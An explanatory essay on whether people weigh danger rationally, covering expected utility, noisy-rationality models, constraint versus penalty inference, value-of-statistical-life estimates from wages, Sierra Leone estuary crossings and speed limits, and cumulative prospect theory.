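# Whether people act rationally in unsafe environments, and what follows for inferring safety constraints from their behaviour

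## What the rational actor assumption says about a person in danger

The rational actor assumption is that a person chooses the action with the best expected outcome, given their beliefs and preferences. Many models of safety behaviour start from this assumption and treat someone near a hazard as knowing the risk and weighing it against the benefits of the risky action.

Suppose a person is deciding whether to cross a busy road. Crossing now instead of waiting for the traffic to clear gains them 1 unit of value in time saved, but they lose 100,000 units if they are hit. If p is the probability of a collision, the expected value of crossing is 1 − 100,000p and the value of waiting is 0, so they should cross only if p is below 1 in 100,000. For example, the expected value of crossing is 0.5 units if p is 1 in 200,000 and −1 unit if p is 1 in 50,000.

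That calculation is an expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes it, for an act A with possible outcomes o, as

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where P_A(o) is the probability of the outcome if the person does A, and U(o) is its utility, a number for how strongly the person prefers it. The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's own example, someone wonders whether to carry an umbrella when rain is 60% likely. One set of utilities scores taking it at 5 and leaving it at 4. Another set, which ranks the possible outcomes in exactly the same order, scores taking it at 4 and leaving it at 4.4, and the advice flips. So it is no use knowing that a pedestrian would rather be late than hit, which is true of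 nearly everyone. A modeller has to know how much rather.

Maximising expected utility is also different from being cautious. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a course text in decision theory, describes 100 sheep that have drunk from a contaminated well and will die without an antidote. About one sheep in a thousand dies even with it. Since the whole flock could still die after treatment, the worst possible outcome is the same either way, and a farmer who considered only worst cases would save money by not buying the antidote. The same reasoning would stop a pedestrian from ever crossing a road.

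DNV's *What is the risk of crossing the road?*, an article from a company that works on industrial safety, puts the average risk of death per crossing in Great Britain at about 1 in 300 million. That is thousands of times below the threshold in the example, but it is weak evidence that British pedestrians are careful maximisers. The figure leaves out collisions that weren't fatal, and it relies on a 1994 survey of one town for the number of roads people cross in a day. It also averages only over the crossings people chose to make, so it excludes the gaps in traffic they turned down.

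### Belief, preference and choice

The definition strictly requires only that a person choose the best action given their beliefs and preferences. In practice, the assumption also includes accurate beliefs about the danger and stable preferences. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin, 1991) discusses this as the difference between a thin theory of rationality, which takes a person's preferences and options as given, and a broad theory, which also asks whether the beliefs and preferences are rational. Safety models usually need more than the thin theory. For example, predicting when pedestrians will cross from the actual traffic requires assuming that their estimate of the risk is close to the actual risk.

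A person can fail on only one of these counts. Suppose a pedestrian believes that the chance of a collision is 1 in a million when it is really 1 in 1,000. Crossing is worth 0.9 units by their estimate, but −99 by the true odds. Stepping out looks reckless to an onlooker, but it is the best choice given the pedestrian's belief. David Hume also placed the fault in the belief. In the passage of the *Treatise* that Lee sets out in *Hume*, he concludes that "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment". He had two kinds of bad judgment in mind, supposing that something exists when it does not and choosing means that cannot achieve the end. A pedestrian might make the first mistake by believing there is a gap in the far lane when there isn't, and the second by walking too slowly to cross in a real gap.

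Jon Elster's chapter *Rational choice* (2015) sets a stricter standard than the thin theory, which requires only that a person choose the best action given their beliefs. Under Elster's standard, the person must also believe what their evidence best supports and have put a sensible amount of effort into collecting that evidence. A pedestrian who steps out without looking, sincerely believing the road is clear, is rational under the thin theory but not under Elster's, because looking would have taken only a second.

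A bad outcome does not prove that the choice was bad. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a doctor recommends a smallpox vaccine during an outbreak, knowing that it kills about one child in a million, and the child dies. The advice was right, given what the doctor knew. The same is true of a pedestrian who crosses a road with a one-in-a-million chance of being hit, and is hit.

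The rational actor assumption can fail because preferences shift. Over breakfast, a commuter values saving a minute at 1 unit and decides to wait for the lights when crossing the road. At the kerb, with the bus pulling in, the same minute feels worth 50 units, and the collision risk the commuter will accept rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000. Each decision is the best one given the commuter's values at the time, but no single set of values explains both. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models reversals of this kind with hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight given to a reward rises disproportionately as it gets closer.

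Preferences can also fail to form an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the classic argument against such preferences. Someone who would swap the footbridge for the zebra crossing, swap the zebra crossing for a dash through traffic, and then pay to swap the dash for the footbridge ends up where they started with less money, and could repeat the cycle. The theory does not specify what people should want, so a parent who runs into traffic after a child may accept a 1 in 10 chance of being hit and still be maximising expected utility.

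The remaining possibility is that the pedestrian knows the odds are 1 in 1,000 and values their life at the usual rate, but chooses badly, stepping out from habit or because everybody else did. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people often make choices they admit were not the best. Only this pedestrian breaks the rational actor assumption in its strict form, but an observer across the street could not tell them from the others.

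### Random error and systematic departure

Taken literally, the assumption leaves no room for mistakes. Everyone with the example's values would cross at odds of 1 in 100,001, and nobody would at 1 in 99,999. Modellers therefore mostly use noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes occur at random:

$$P(\text{action}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value of action})$$

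*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models from human ratings, still describes this as the standard model of human decision-making. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With β near 0 the values drop out and the person chooses at random. With β very large they almost always choose the best action. For the pedestrian, who can only cross or wait, the formula gives these chances of crossing:

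| Collision probability | Value of crossing | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | +0.5 | 50% | 51% | 62% | 92% |
| 1 in 50,000 | −1 | 50% | 48% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −9 | 50% | 29% | 0.01% | practically 0 |

In this model, small mistakes are common, but mistakes become much less likely very fast as they get larger. That is a strong assumption about danger, where the large mistakes are the ones that matter. If a pedestrian steps out when the model gives that a probability of 1 in 10,000, a modeller who has fixed β at 1 will tend to infer that this person values safety less than most.

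β can also only be interpreted relative to the scale of the utilities. Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change what an expected-utility maximiser chooses, but in the noisy model it has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore omit β from their notation and let the scale of the rewards determine how noisy the choices are.

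One derivation of the exponential formula, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), starts from a person who settles for results within some margin of the best. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The exponential formula is the one that assumes nothing further about the person (technically, the one with maximum entropy), and β falls as the margin widens. The formula is therefore a reasonable default for an observer who knows little, but the derivation isn't evidence that people choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as an alternative. In these models, which are common in marketing research, a random disturbance shifts each option's utility and the person then picks the option with the highest. The two approaches give identical choices only for one particular shape of disturbance.

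A bigger difficulty is that noisy rationality treats errors as having no predictable direction and as unaffected by past choices, whereas systematic departures from rational choice do go in a predictable direction. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes A for four days. If the person's values are known and fixed, noisy rationality still gives B as the likely choice on day five, because past choices do not enter the formula, although anyone watching would expect A. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole habits of action rather than single trips, so four days on route A make a fifth more likely.

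Several experiments have found that pedestrians accept a given time gap more often when the car is faster. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) includes this effect in its review of crossing behaviour, though it credits the finding to only some of the studies. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a virtual-reality experiment in which 20 people stood at a zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to go. In one pair of trials the car was 4.58 seconds away, once at 25 km/h from 32 metres and once at 50 km/h from 64 metres. The time available is the same and the faster car would do more damage, so someone who saw the situation accurately would have no reason to prefer stepping out in front of it. The preference for the faster car is systematic,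 so it does not cancel out over many crossings as random error would.

### Rationality as a standard and as a forecast

So far "rational" has had two meanings: a normative standard for how people should decide, and a way to predict what they will do, however they reach their decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two. It says that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations, but that this does not settle how people ought to choose.

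A model that assumes people are rational can also predict their behaviour when their beliefs are not rational. Elster's *Rational choice* gives the example of smoking. Smokers and non-smokers both process information in ways that lead them to overestimate its dangers, but smokers also discount the risk to themselves. If the two errors cancel, a smoker holds the same belief as an unbiased observer, and the model predicts well even though the belief is accurate only by chance. That may be good enough for a road planner predicting how many people will cross at a junction. It is less reliable for inferring a person's values from their behaviour, because the errors may not cancel in the next situation.

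Expected utility theory is also disputed as a standard for how people should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion article on its rivals, calls it the prevailing theory and lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Probabilities are normally imprecise at a kerb, where nobody knows p to within a factor of ten. If death is treated as infinitely bad, every crossing with any risk of death has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory cannot rank a careful crossing above a blindfolded one.

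### Constraints and penalties

The 100,000 units in the example are a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. If the gain from crossing rises from 1 to 1,000, the acceptable risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. A constraint requires that a state or action be avoided, or its probability kept below a set limit, however large the reward. A pedestrian with the rule "never cross if the chance of a collision is 1 in 100,000 or more" behaves exactly like the maximiser as long as the gain stays at 1, but if it rises to 1,000, only the maximiser will take a bigger risk.

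Scobee and Sastry regard a self-driving car's duty not to hit pedestrians as more naturally a constraint than a penalty. They remove forbidden actions from those available, then apply noisy rationality to the rest. Under this hard constraint, a forbidden action has zero probability however error-prone the person is, whereas a penalty would only make it unlikely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also describes soft constraints, which limit the average cost, so some trips may exceed the limit if others fall below it. If a collision counts as a cost of 1, the average cost is the collision probability, and the pedestrian's rule is a soft constraint with a limit of 1 in 100,000.

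The survey by Liu and colleagues also includes an example of why the difference between a constraint and a penalty matters. A traveller can take a short path worth 10 or a longer one worth 9, and always takes the longer. Some spot on the short path may be off limits, or it may carry a penalty of, say, 2, which reduces the short path's value to 8. Both explanations fit the traveller's behaviour so far. But if the longer path deteriorates until it is worth 7, a traveller facing the penalty will switch to the short path, while one facing the constraint will still take the longer path.

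The contrast is less sharp within one fixed problem. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that a large enough penalty can reproduce a constraint, and that the size needed depends on the situation's dynamics and its other rewards. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as the square of the violation, typically has to grow without limit to match the constraint exactly, and only certain penalties with a kink match it at a finite size. So the case for treating constraints separately rests on what happens when circumstances change. Those changes are also what matter for constraint inference, which means working out which constraints a person obeys from what they do and do not do.

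### Three accounts of the pedestrian

Researchers give three competing accounts of what people in danger are doing:

- People weigh danger against benefit roughly as expected utility theory describes, so their choices show what safety is worth to them.
- People misjudge danger in predictable ways, for example through probability weighting, which means treating a probability as larger or smaller than it is when choosing.
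- People show bounded rationality, choosing sensibly under limits of time, information, perception or computation.

Researchers already disagree about whether pedestrians who favour gaps in front of faster cars are making a mistake. Earlier researchers described the habit as a bias in judging when a car will arrive. Wang and colleagues gave a simulated pedestrian noisy eyesight and a dislike of looming objects, then let it learn by trial and error to cross as well as it could. They found that it developed the same habit.

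## The case that people weigh danger against benefit

Defenders of this view claim that people choose much as they would if they had calculated the risks and benefits, though few think anyone actually calculates before crossing a road. If the claim is right, a modeller can predict people's choices from the risks and benefits, or infer from the choices how much people value safety.

### Predicting as if people did the sums

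The usual defence comes from economics. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. His first example is the formula for how far a body falls in a given time, which assumes a vacuum. The formula predicts almost exactly when a compact ball dropped from a roof will land, even though the air pressure is 15 pounds per square inch, but it is very inaccurate for a feather. Testing the formula's predictions reveals this difference, whereas debating whether 15 is close to zero would not.

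Friedman's human example is an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if solving the equations for the angles. The player doesn't solve them, but has to be able to get the same results some other way to be an expert. Likewise, a pedestrian who has never heard of expected utility could cross roads much as someone maximising it would. Friedman thought the objection that people don't calculate was beside the point unless the critic had a theory that predicted better across as wide a range of cases.

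He also gave a reason to expect good predictions about firms. Whatever drives its decisions, even habit or chance, a company will prosper if it happens to act as a maximiser would and lose money if it doesn't. People who misjudge danger are corrected much less often. At DNV's average of one death in 300 million crossings, someone who crosses four roads a day for 60 years has about a 0.03% chance of dying that way. A pedestrian who runs ten times the average risk has about a 0.3% chance, so 997 in 1,000 of them die of something else. Pedestrians learn some caution from near misses and from parents who shout at them, but natural selection among them is very weak.

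Friedman also limited his own argument by noting that a hypothesis may correctly predict how an industry will set its prices without predicting whether there will be enough evidence of a conspiracy to take the firms to court. A hypothesis that succeeds at one task has only indirect support for use in another, and he built the as-if defence to justify forecasts of behaviour, not inferences about what people value.

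### Ascribing beliefs and desires

Some philosophers think we have to presume a good deal of rationality in a person before we can ascribe any beliefs or desires to them. Chater and Oaksford (2004), in *Rationality, rational analysis and human reasoning*, give the example of a motorist who slows down near a pedestrian crossing. The natural explanation is that the motorist saw people about to cross, wanted to avoid hitting them, and believed that might happen without slowing down. This explains the slowing only if the motorist tends to act on such beliefs and desires in a way that makes sense. Otherwise the same beliefs and desires could just as well have led the motorist to speed up.

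Davidson (2004) argues in *Problems of Rationality* that an observer trying to work out what a stranger thinks must start by assuming that the stranger is right about most things and wants roughly what the observer wants, including security and freedom from pain. The observer then makes exceptions as evidence comes in. Davidson's reason is that beliefs depend on each other. For example, nobody can think that a piece of ice is melting without having many true beliefs about ice, water and cold.

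Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turns the idea into a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the person as a rational agent.
2. Work out what they ought to believe, given where they are and what they have seen.
3. Work out what they ought to want, starting with survival and the absence of pain.
4. Predict that they will do what serves those wants in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett predicts behaviour by assuming perfect rationality, then revising downwards when a person falls short of it. By this method, we would expect a pedestrian who sees a lorry approaching to wait. The method works so often that people notice only the exceptions. Few people would believe a man who watched somebody load a gun and later said he didn't know it was loaded.

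This is a good argument against the view that people near danger act at random, but it gives much less support to a model that assumes they know whether a risk is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000. Davidson allows for plenty of disagreement and error about details, provided there is background agreement. In Dennett's second step, we credit people with true beliefs about things they have been exposed to, but a worker is exposed to an unguarded blade, not to the death rate for the trade. A critic can also follow Dennett's procedure and still treat other people's rationality as something to discover.

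Davidson's account of irrationality creates a further difficulty. He describes walking into his neighbour's house by mistake. He thought the neighbour's wife was being kind when she offered him a drink, and he supposed that his own wife had rearranged the furniture when it looked different. Each thought made sense if he was at home. He judges that he was irrational only because he had departed from his own standards for weighing evidence, and he holds that no belief is irrational by itself, however wrong. A worker who badly underestimates a danger may therefore be perfectly rational, so defending the worker's good sense does not help us infer their values from the job they took.

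### A working model of behaviour in danger

Safety researchers have had a more practical reason to assume rationality, since it breaks behaviour into steps they can check. In *Individual Behavior in the Control of Danger*, Hale and Glendon (1987) objected to the habit of treating workers as the root cause of accidents. They pointed out that a piece of metal always responds to heat in the same way, whereas a person may enjoy the heat, reduce it or move away, depending on what they think it will do to them and what options they have. Their model follows an individual through the stages of dealing with a physical danger, and the book covers detecting a hazard, labelling and assessing it as dangerous, taking responsibility for it, and having a plan or procedure to deal with it.

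A farm worker who reaches into a running machine may not have noticed that it was running, may have noticed but thought it harmless, or may have expected somebody else to switch it off. A warning light might help in the first case and training in the second, while the third calls for a clear rule about who switches the machine off. Glendon and others later used the model to analyse the errors behind deaths in agriculture.

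Glendon (1999) noted that the model assumed people in danger behave more or less rationally, making a logical series of decisions and acting on them, and that it left out emotion. It also covered only pure risks, which can end badly or at best neutrally, and not speculative risks such as investments, which can pay off. But pedestrians gain time by crossing and workers earn more by taking dangerous jobs, so a model of pure risk describes how people control a danger better than it describes why they accept one.

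A logical series of decisions is also an odd description of familiar work, as Hale and Glendon knew. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Risk Perception* (2011), a reference article from the International Labour Organization, quotes their remark that "Being constantly conscious of danger is a reasonable definition of paranoia". It gives the example of cotton-mill workers who cut threads with a sharp knife and protect themselves by always cutting away from the hand that holds the thread. They should learn this habit from the outset, and they do not assess each cut. Friedman's defence suits this case well, because the habit leads to the same action as a calculation would. The actions can differ if the knife or the pay changes and the habit doesn't.

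Economists use the assumption that people weigh danger against benefit to make numerical predictions. Other things equal, dangerous jobs should pay more than safe ones, and people whose time is valuable should pay more to save it. León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, acknowledge that people often struggle to choose rationally when probabilities are very low. They still use expected utility, partly because they know of no widely accepted alternative that handles this problem and yields meaningful valuations. This is a sensible reason to use the model, but it isn't evidence that the valuations are right.

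### From a wage to the value of a statistical life

The best known of these valuations is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money people accept for bearing a risk of death, or pay to reduce it, scaled up to one expected death. It can be derived from the extra pay that just compensates a worker for extra danger.

Suppose a worker earns w a year and has a probability p of dying at work in that year. The wage gives them utility u(w) if they survive, and death counts as zero, so their expected utility is (1 − p)u(w). Now raise the risk by a small amount dp, and raise the wage by dw, just enough to leave the worker no better or worse off. The gain from the extra pay must then equal the loss from the extra danger:

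$$(1-p)\,u'(w)\,dw = u(w)\,dp$$

Here u′(w) is the extra utility from one more dollar. Rearranging gives the pay the worker needs per unit of risk:

$$\text{VSL} = \frac{dw}{dp} = \frac{u(w)}{(1-p)\,u'(w)}$$

The numerator is what the worker would lose by dying, and the denominator is the value to them of another dollar, allowing for the chance that they won't be alive to spend it. A rich worker should demand more than a poor one for the same risk, because an extra dollar matters less to the rich.

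In practice, researchers divide a difference in pay by a difference in risk. Suppose two jobs are identical except that one pays $500 a year more and carries an extra 1 in 20,000 chance of death. For a worker who can't choose between them,

$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\$500}{1/20{,}000} = \$10{,}000{,}000$$

If 20,000 such workers take the riskier job, they receive $10 million in total, and one of them would be expected to die as a result. This does not mean that any of them would accept certain death for $10 million. The formula describes small changes in risk, and as p approaches 1, the pay required per unit of risk grows without limit.

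Only a worker who is indifferent between accepting and refusing the danger for $500 has a VSL of exactly $10 million. Someone who gladly accepts has a lower VSL, and someone who refuses has a higher one. Employers fill dangerous jobs first with the people who mind the danger least, so the market premium is just enough to attract the last worker they needed to hire, and more cautious people would ask for more.

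### Crossing the estuary to Freetown

León and Miguel looked for the same trade-off among travellers in Sierra Leone. The international airport is across an estuary from the capital, Freetown, and driving around it takes more than six hours, so travellers cross by ferry, water taxi, hovercraft or helicopter. In August and September 2012 the researchers' team interviewed 561 travellers at the landings. They also asked about earlier journeys, which brought the total to 1,793 trips. They estimated the risk of each crossing from accident reports going back to 2005.

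| Crossing | Fare | Time | Deaths per 100,000 passenger trips | Share of trips in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | $2 (VIP $5) | 100 minutes, including a bus | 4.43 | 57% |
| Water taxi | $40 | 45 minutes | 2.55 | 25% |
| Hovercraft | $35 to $60 | 40 minutes | 3.88 | 16% |
| Helicopter | Highest | 12 minutes | 18.41 | 2% |

The water taxi costs $38 more than the ferry but saves 55 minutes. For a traveller whose time is worth $13 an hour, the time saved is worth about $12, so the taxi's net extra cost is $26. The taxi also reduces the risk of death by 1.88 in 100,000, and dividing $26 by that reduction gives about $1.4 million. In the model, the traveller takes the taxi if they value a statistical life at more than this, and otherwise takes the ferry. For someone earning $47.60 an hour, the average among non-Africans in the sample, the time saved is worth more than the difference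 in fares, so the taxi is both cheaper overall and safer.

León and Miguel gave each crossing a utility made up of the value of arriving alive, the fare, the cost of the time and a random disturbance. For the disturbance, they chose the only distribution that makes a random-utility model match noisy rationality. They then estimated how strongly safety and cost affected the choices overall, rather than traveller by traveller, and divided one effect by the other. The scale of the utilities, which can't be separated from β, cancels in that ratio.

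The resulting VSL was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for non-Africans, with wide margins of error. These estimates account for travellers' ratings of each crossing's noise, comfort, crowding and clientele. Without those ratings, the estimates were $295,000 for Africans and $1.01 million for non-Africans. Helicopters are loud as well as dangerous, so a researcher who ignores noise may mistake a dislike of noise for a dislike of risk.

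The data did not support one of the model's predictions. People whose time is worth less money should favour the slow, cheap ferry, but ferry passengers were not significantly poorer than the others.

### Fishing crews and the trouble with wages

Most estimates of the VSL come from wages, and the evidence that unpleasant jobs pay more has long been mixed. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* traces the theory to Adam Smith in 1776. It quotes a 1980 review by Brown, who found "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions", and adds that newer studies of changes that resemble experiments have revived interest in the theory.

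One explanation for the exceptions is that able workers can afford to give up some pay for safety. Suppose one person could earn $60,000 in a dangerous job but takes a safe one at $58,000, while another could earn $40,000 in a safe job but takes a dangerous one at $41,000. Both have traded pay against risk as the theory predicts. But an economist who compares the two jobs will find that the dangerous one pays $17,000 less.

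Common ways of correcting for differences in workers' ability, such as following the same people as they change jobs, can greatly amplify another bias. Lavetti and Schmutte (2016) found this in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, using records of all formal-sector jobs in Brazil from 2003 to 2010. The bias arises because people don't change jobs at random. A worker who leaves a bad employer for a good one may get higher pay and less danger in the same move, so workers appear to give up no pay for safety.

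Lavetti (2020), in *The Estimation of Compensating Wage Differentials*, avoided both problems by surveying deckhands on commercial fishing boats in the Alaskan Bering Sea over several seasons. Weather and policy changes altered the danger and the pay for the same deckhand on the same boat, so he did not have to compare different people or employers. Commercial fishing in the United States had a fatality rate 33 times that of the average worker in 2010, according to the maritime news site gCaptain. Lavetti found that the usual methods gave biased estimates in this setting, and he could separate the bias due to the worker, the boat and the match between them.

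This is good evidence that some of the awkward results in wage studies come from the methods and not from workers ignoring danger. But Lavetti also found that deckhands' aversion to a little more risk fell as the risk rose, whereas the formula above predicts that, at a fixed wage, the required pay per unit of risk rises very slightly with p. Lavetti points out that the result is still consistent with ordinary preferences, but it means that a VSL estimated from office workers can't simply be applied to deckhands on a crab boat.

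### Speed limits

Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, studied a choice made by state governments. In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate roads from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In states that did so, speeds rose by about 2.5 miles per hour, or 4%, and fatality rates rose by roughly 35%. For the 21 states with complete data, Ashenfelter and Greenstone calculated that drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third.

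A state that accepted this bargain must have valued the hours more than the life, so $1.54 million is an upper bound on the VSL. To estimate the VSL itself, the researchers also modelled which states adopted the higher limit. The model mostly gave lower values, but they were very imprecise.

The bound depends on states having foreseen the number of deaths. If legislators had expected half as many, they would have thought they were saving 250,000 hours for each life lost, and the bound would double to about $3.1 million. States also made the decision, so it is weak evidence of how an individual driver weighs danger when choosing a speed.

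### Knowledge and freedom

All these calculations divide by the actual risk, because accident records supply it, but people respond to the risk they believe they face. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, research from 1985 found that railway shunters, miners, and forest and construction workers dramatically underestimate the danger of their most common tasks. Suppose the worker who accepts $500 for an extra 1 in 20,000 risk believes that it is 1 in 40,000. The standard calculation still gives $10 million per expected death, but using the worker's own estimate of the risk would give $20 million.

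León and Miguel asked their travellers to rank the crossings by safety. Most (63%) correctly picked the helicopter as the most dangerous, but 60% thought the ferry was the safest, when it was the second most dangerous. Only 7% picked the water taxi as the safest. Among ferry passengers, 84% gave safety as a reason for taking it. The model treats these passengers as accepting extra danger to save money, but many of them thought the cheapest boat was also the safest. Someone who believed that might take the ferry even if they valued their life at $10 million.

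Friedman distrusted interviews as evidence. He compared asking businessmen how they decide with asking octogenarians to explain their long lives. His objection is fair when interviews are used to refute a forecast. But a value of a statistical life (VSL) is a claim about what the traveller was trading, so interviews can count against it. A traveller who saw no extra danger wasn't trading safety for money.

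León and Miguel have a better reply. If ignorance explained the results, well-informed travellers should give different values from the rest. Sierra Leoneans, who would have heard about the accidents in the local news, did not differ significantly from other Africans, and leaving out people's first trips hardly changed the estimate. This is some evidence against ignorance, though both comparisons would miss a mistake that everyone shared. The travellers may also have been right about the boats. The water taxi's figure rests on a single recorded accident, and a second one as deadly would have doubled it to 5.1 per 100,000, above the ferry's.

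The other requirement is that people are free to choose. The estuary is a good setting because Sierra Leoneans who want to fly abroad have to cross it whether they are bold or timid. About 40% of travellers had someone else paying for at least part of the trip, but the estimate was nearly the same for those who paid for themselves. Poor people often have far less choice. León and Miguel cite research by Kremer and colleagues in rural Kenya, which estimated from how far people would walk to cleaner water that they would pay under $1,000 to avert a child's death from diarrhoea. León and Miguel list a lack of cash and a lack of information among the possible explanations for such low spending on health. If either is the reason, the figure does not measure how much parents value their children's lives.

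### Why the estimates differ so much

León and Miguel report that most previous estimates of the value of a statistical life in rich countries fall between $1 million and $9.2 million. At the low end, a worker would accept an extra death risk of 1 in 2,000 for $500; at the high end, the worker would accept only 1 in 18,400 for the same money. A critic can reasonably say that if people were weighing danger against money, the estimates should not depend so heavily on which setting the researcher studied.

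Defenders reply that the VSL was always expected to vary with income, the level of risk and the kind of people who take a particular job. They can also attribute some of the spread to biases in wage studies and to publication bias, which Ashenfelter and Greenstone have argued elsewhere pushes the published figures up. These replies are reasonable, but without independent checks, critics can object that any behaviour could be called rational.

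Income provides one such check, and the results are mixed. *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life* (León and Miguel, 2013), the earlier version of the Sierra Leone study, found that the VSL rose by 1.77% for each 1% rise in income, and that earnings could largely account for the gap in VSL between Africans and non-Africans. The 2016 version reported the same average VSLs as the earlier one, but found that the VSL rose by less than 1% for each 1% rise in income, and that earnings and fatalism together accounted for only about a third of the gap.

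Fatalism is the bigger problem of the two for anyone inferring values from choices. León and Miguel found that travellers who felt they had little control over their lives tended to have a lower VSL, and they treat fatalism as a cultural attitude that affects willingness to pay for safety. But fatalism could equally be a belief about the odds. Someone who thinks fate has already fixed the day of their death has no reason to pay $38 more for a safer boat, however much they want to live.

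## The case that people misjudge danger in predictable ways

Most of the travellers crossing to Freetown wrongly believed that the ferry was the safest boat. If their errors had been random, their answers would have been spread across all four ways of crossing. Critics of the rational actor assumption argue that mistakes about danger usually go in the same direction, as these did, so a modeller who knows the direction can predict them.

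### Cumulative prospect theory

The best-known model of this kind is cumulative prospect theory, which *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) fitted to people's choices between gambles. Like expected utility theory, it multiplies each outcome's value by a weight and adds up the results. But the values depend on the person's starting point, and the weights can differ from the probabilities.

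The place a person starts from is the reference point, usually the way things are now. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from that point and not by their total wealth. Losses matter more than gains of the same size, which is loss aversion. Faced with an even chance of losing $100, people in the experiment wanted the other side of the bet to pay about $202. Changes also matter less the further they are from the reference point, which is diminishing sensitivity. For example, going from a $10 loss to a $20 loss feels worse than going from $1,010 to $1,020. With the typical figures from the experiment, the value of a change x is

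$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

Diminishing sensitivity applies to probabilities too, measured from the two ends of the scale. Raising a risk from 0 to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, has more effect on people than raising it from 40% to 50%. Tversky and Kahneman captured this with a weighting function:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

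If δ is 1, the weight is just the probability. Their estimate was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. For a 1% risk of a loss, this gives

$$w(0.01) = \frac{0.01^{0.69}}{\left(0.01^{0.69} + 0.99^{0.69}\right)^{1/0.69}} = \frac{0.0417}{1.051} \approx 0.04$$

so the person treats a 1% risk as if it were about 4%. Other probabilities give these weights:

| Probability of the loss | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
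|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the decision | 0.8% | 4% | 11% | 17% | 45% | 77% | 95% |

Removing a 10% risk altogether lowers the weight by 17 points, while cutting a 50% risk to 40% lowers it by only 6.

The theory is "cumulative" because it weights the combined chance of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one. Suppose a cyclist has a 1% chance of an accident costing $1,000 and a 4% chance of one costing $100. The worse accident gets the weight for 1%, which is 4%. The milder one gets the weight for 5%, the chance of either accident, minus the weight for 1%, which leaves about 7%. The worse accident counts for four times its probability and the milder one for less than twice. An earlier version of the theory transformed each probability separately, and could imply that people would choose a plainly inferior option unless they had already ruled it out.

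In prospect theory, changing the reference point can be enough to change a decision. Suppose two cyclists have the same attitude to risk and differ only in what they are used to. Each can rent a locker for $12 or leave a $400 bicycle in the street, where the chance of theft is 1%. The expected loss from theft is $4, so someone minimising expected cost would not rent the locker. The cyclist who normally leaves the bicycle outside regards the $12 as a loss, with a value of −20.0. The risk of theft has a value of −17.4, so this cyclist leaves the bicycle in the street. The cyclist who normally rents the locker regards the $12 as a possible saving. Skipping the locker offers a 99% chance of gaining $12, worth 8.1, and a 1% chance of losing $388, worth −16.9. The total is negative, so this cyclist keeps renting.

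Tversky and Kahneman based these estimates on 25 graduate students, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student treated a 1% risk of losing $400 as equivalent to a sure loss of $14, although the expected loss is $4. For a 1% risk of losing $200, the equivalent was $3. The formula gives about $10 and $5, so it roughly captures the size of the effect but doesn't match either answer.

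The students made the cautious choice 80% of the time when the probability of a loss was 10% or less, but gambled 87% of the time when it was 50% or more. This suggests that a skipper may carry on into a storm, and probably lose something worse, rather than accept the certain loss of the catch. The pattern reversed for gains, and 22 of the 25 students showed the full pattern across gains and losses. Individual answers were much less stable, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between the prices students gave the same gamble in two sessions. A modeller can therefore rely more on the pattern in a group than on an estimate for one person.

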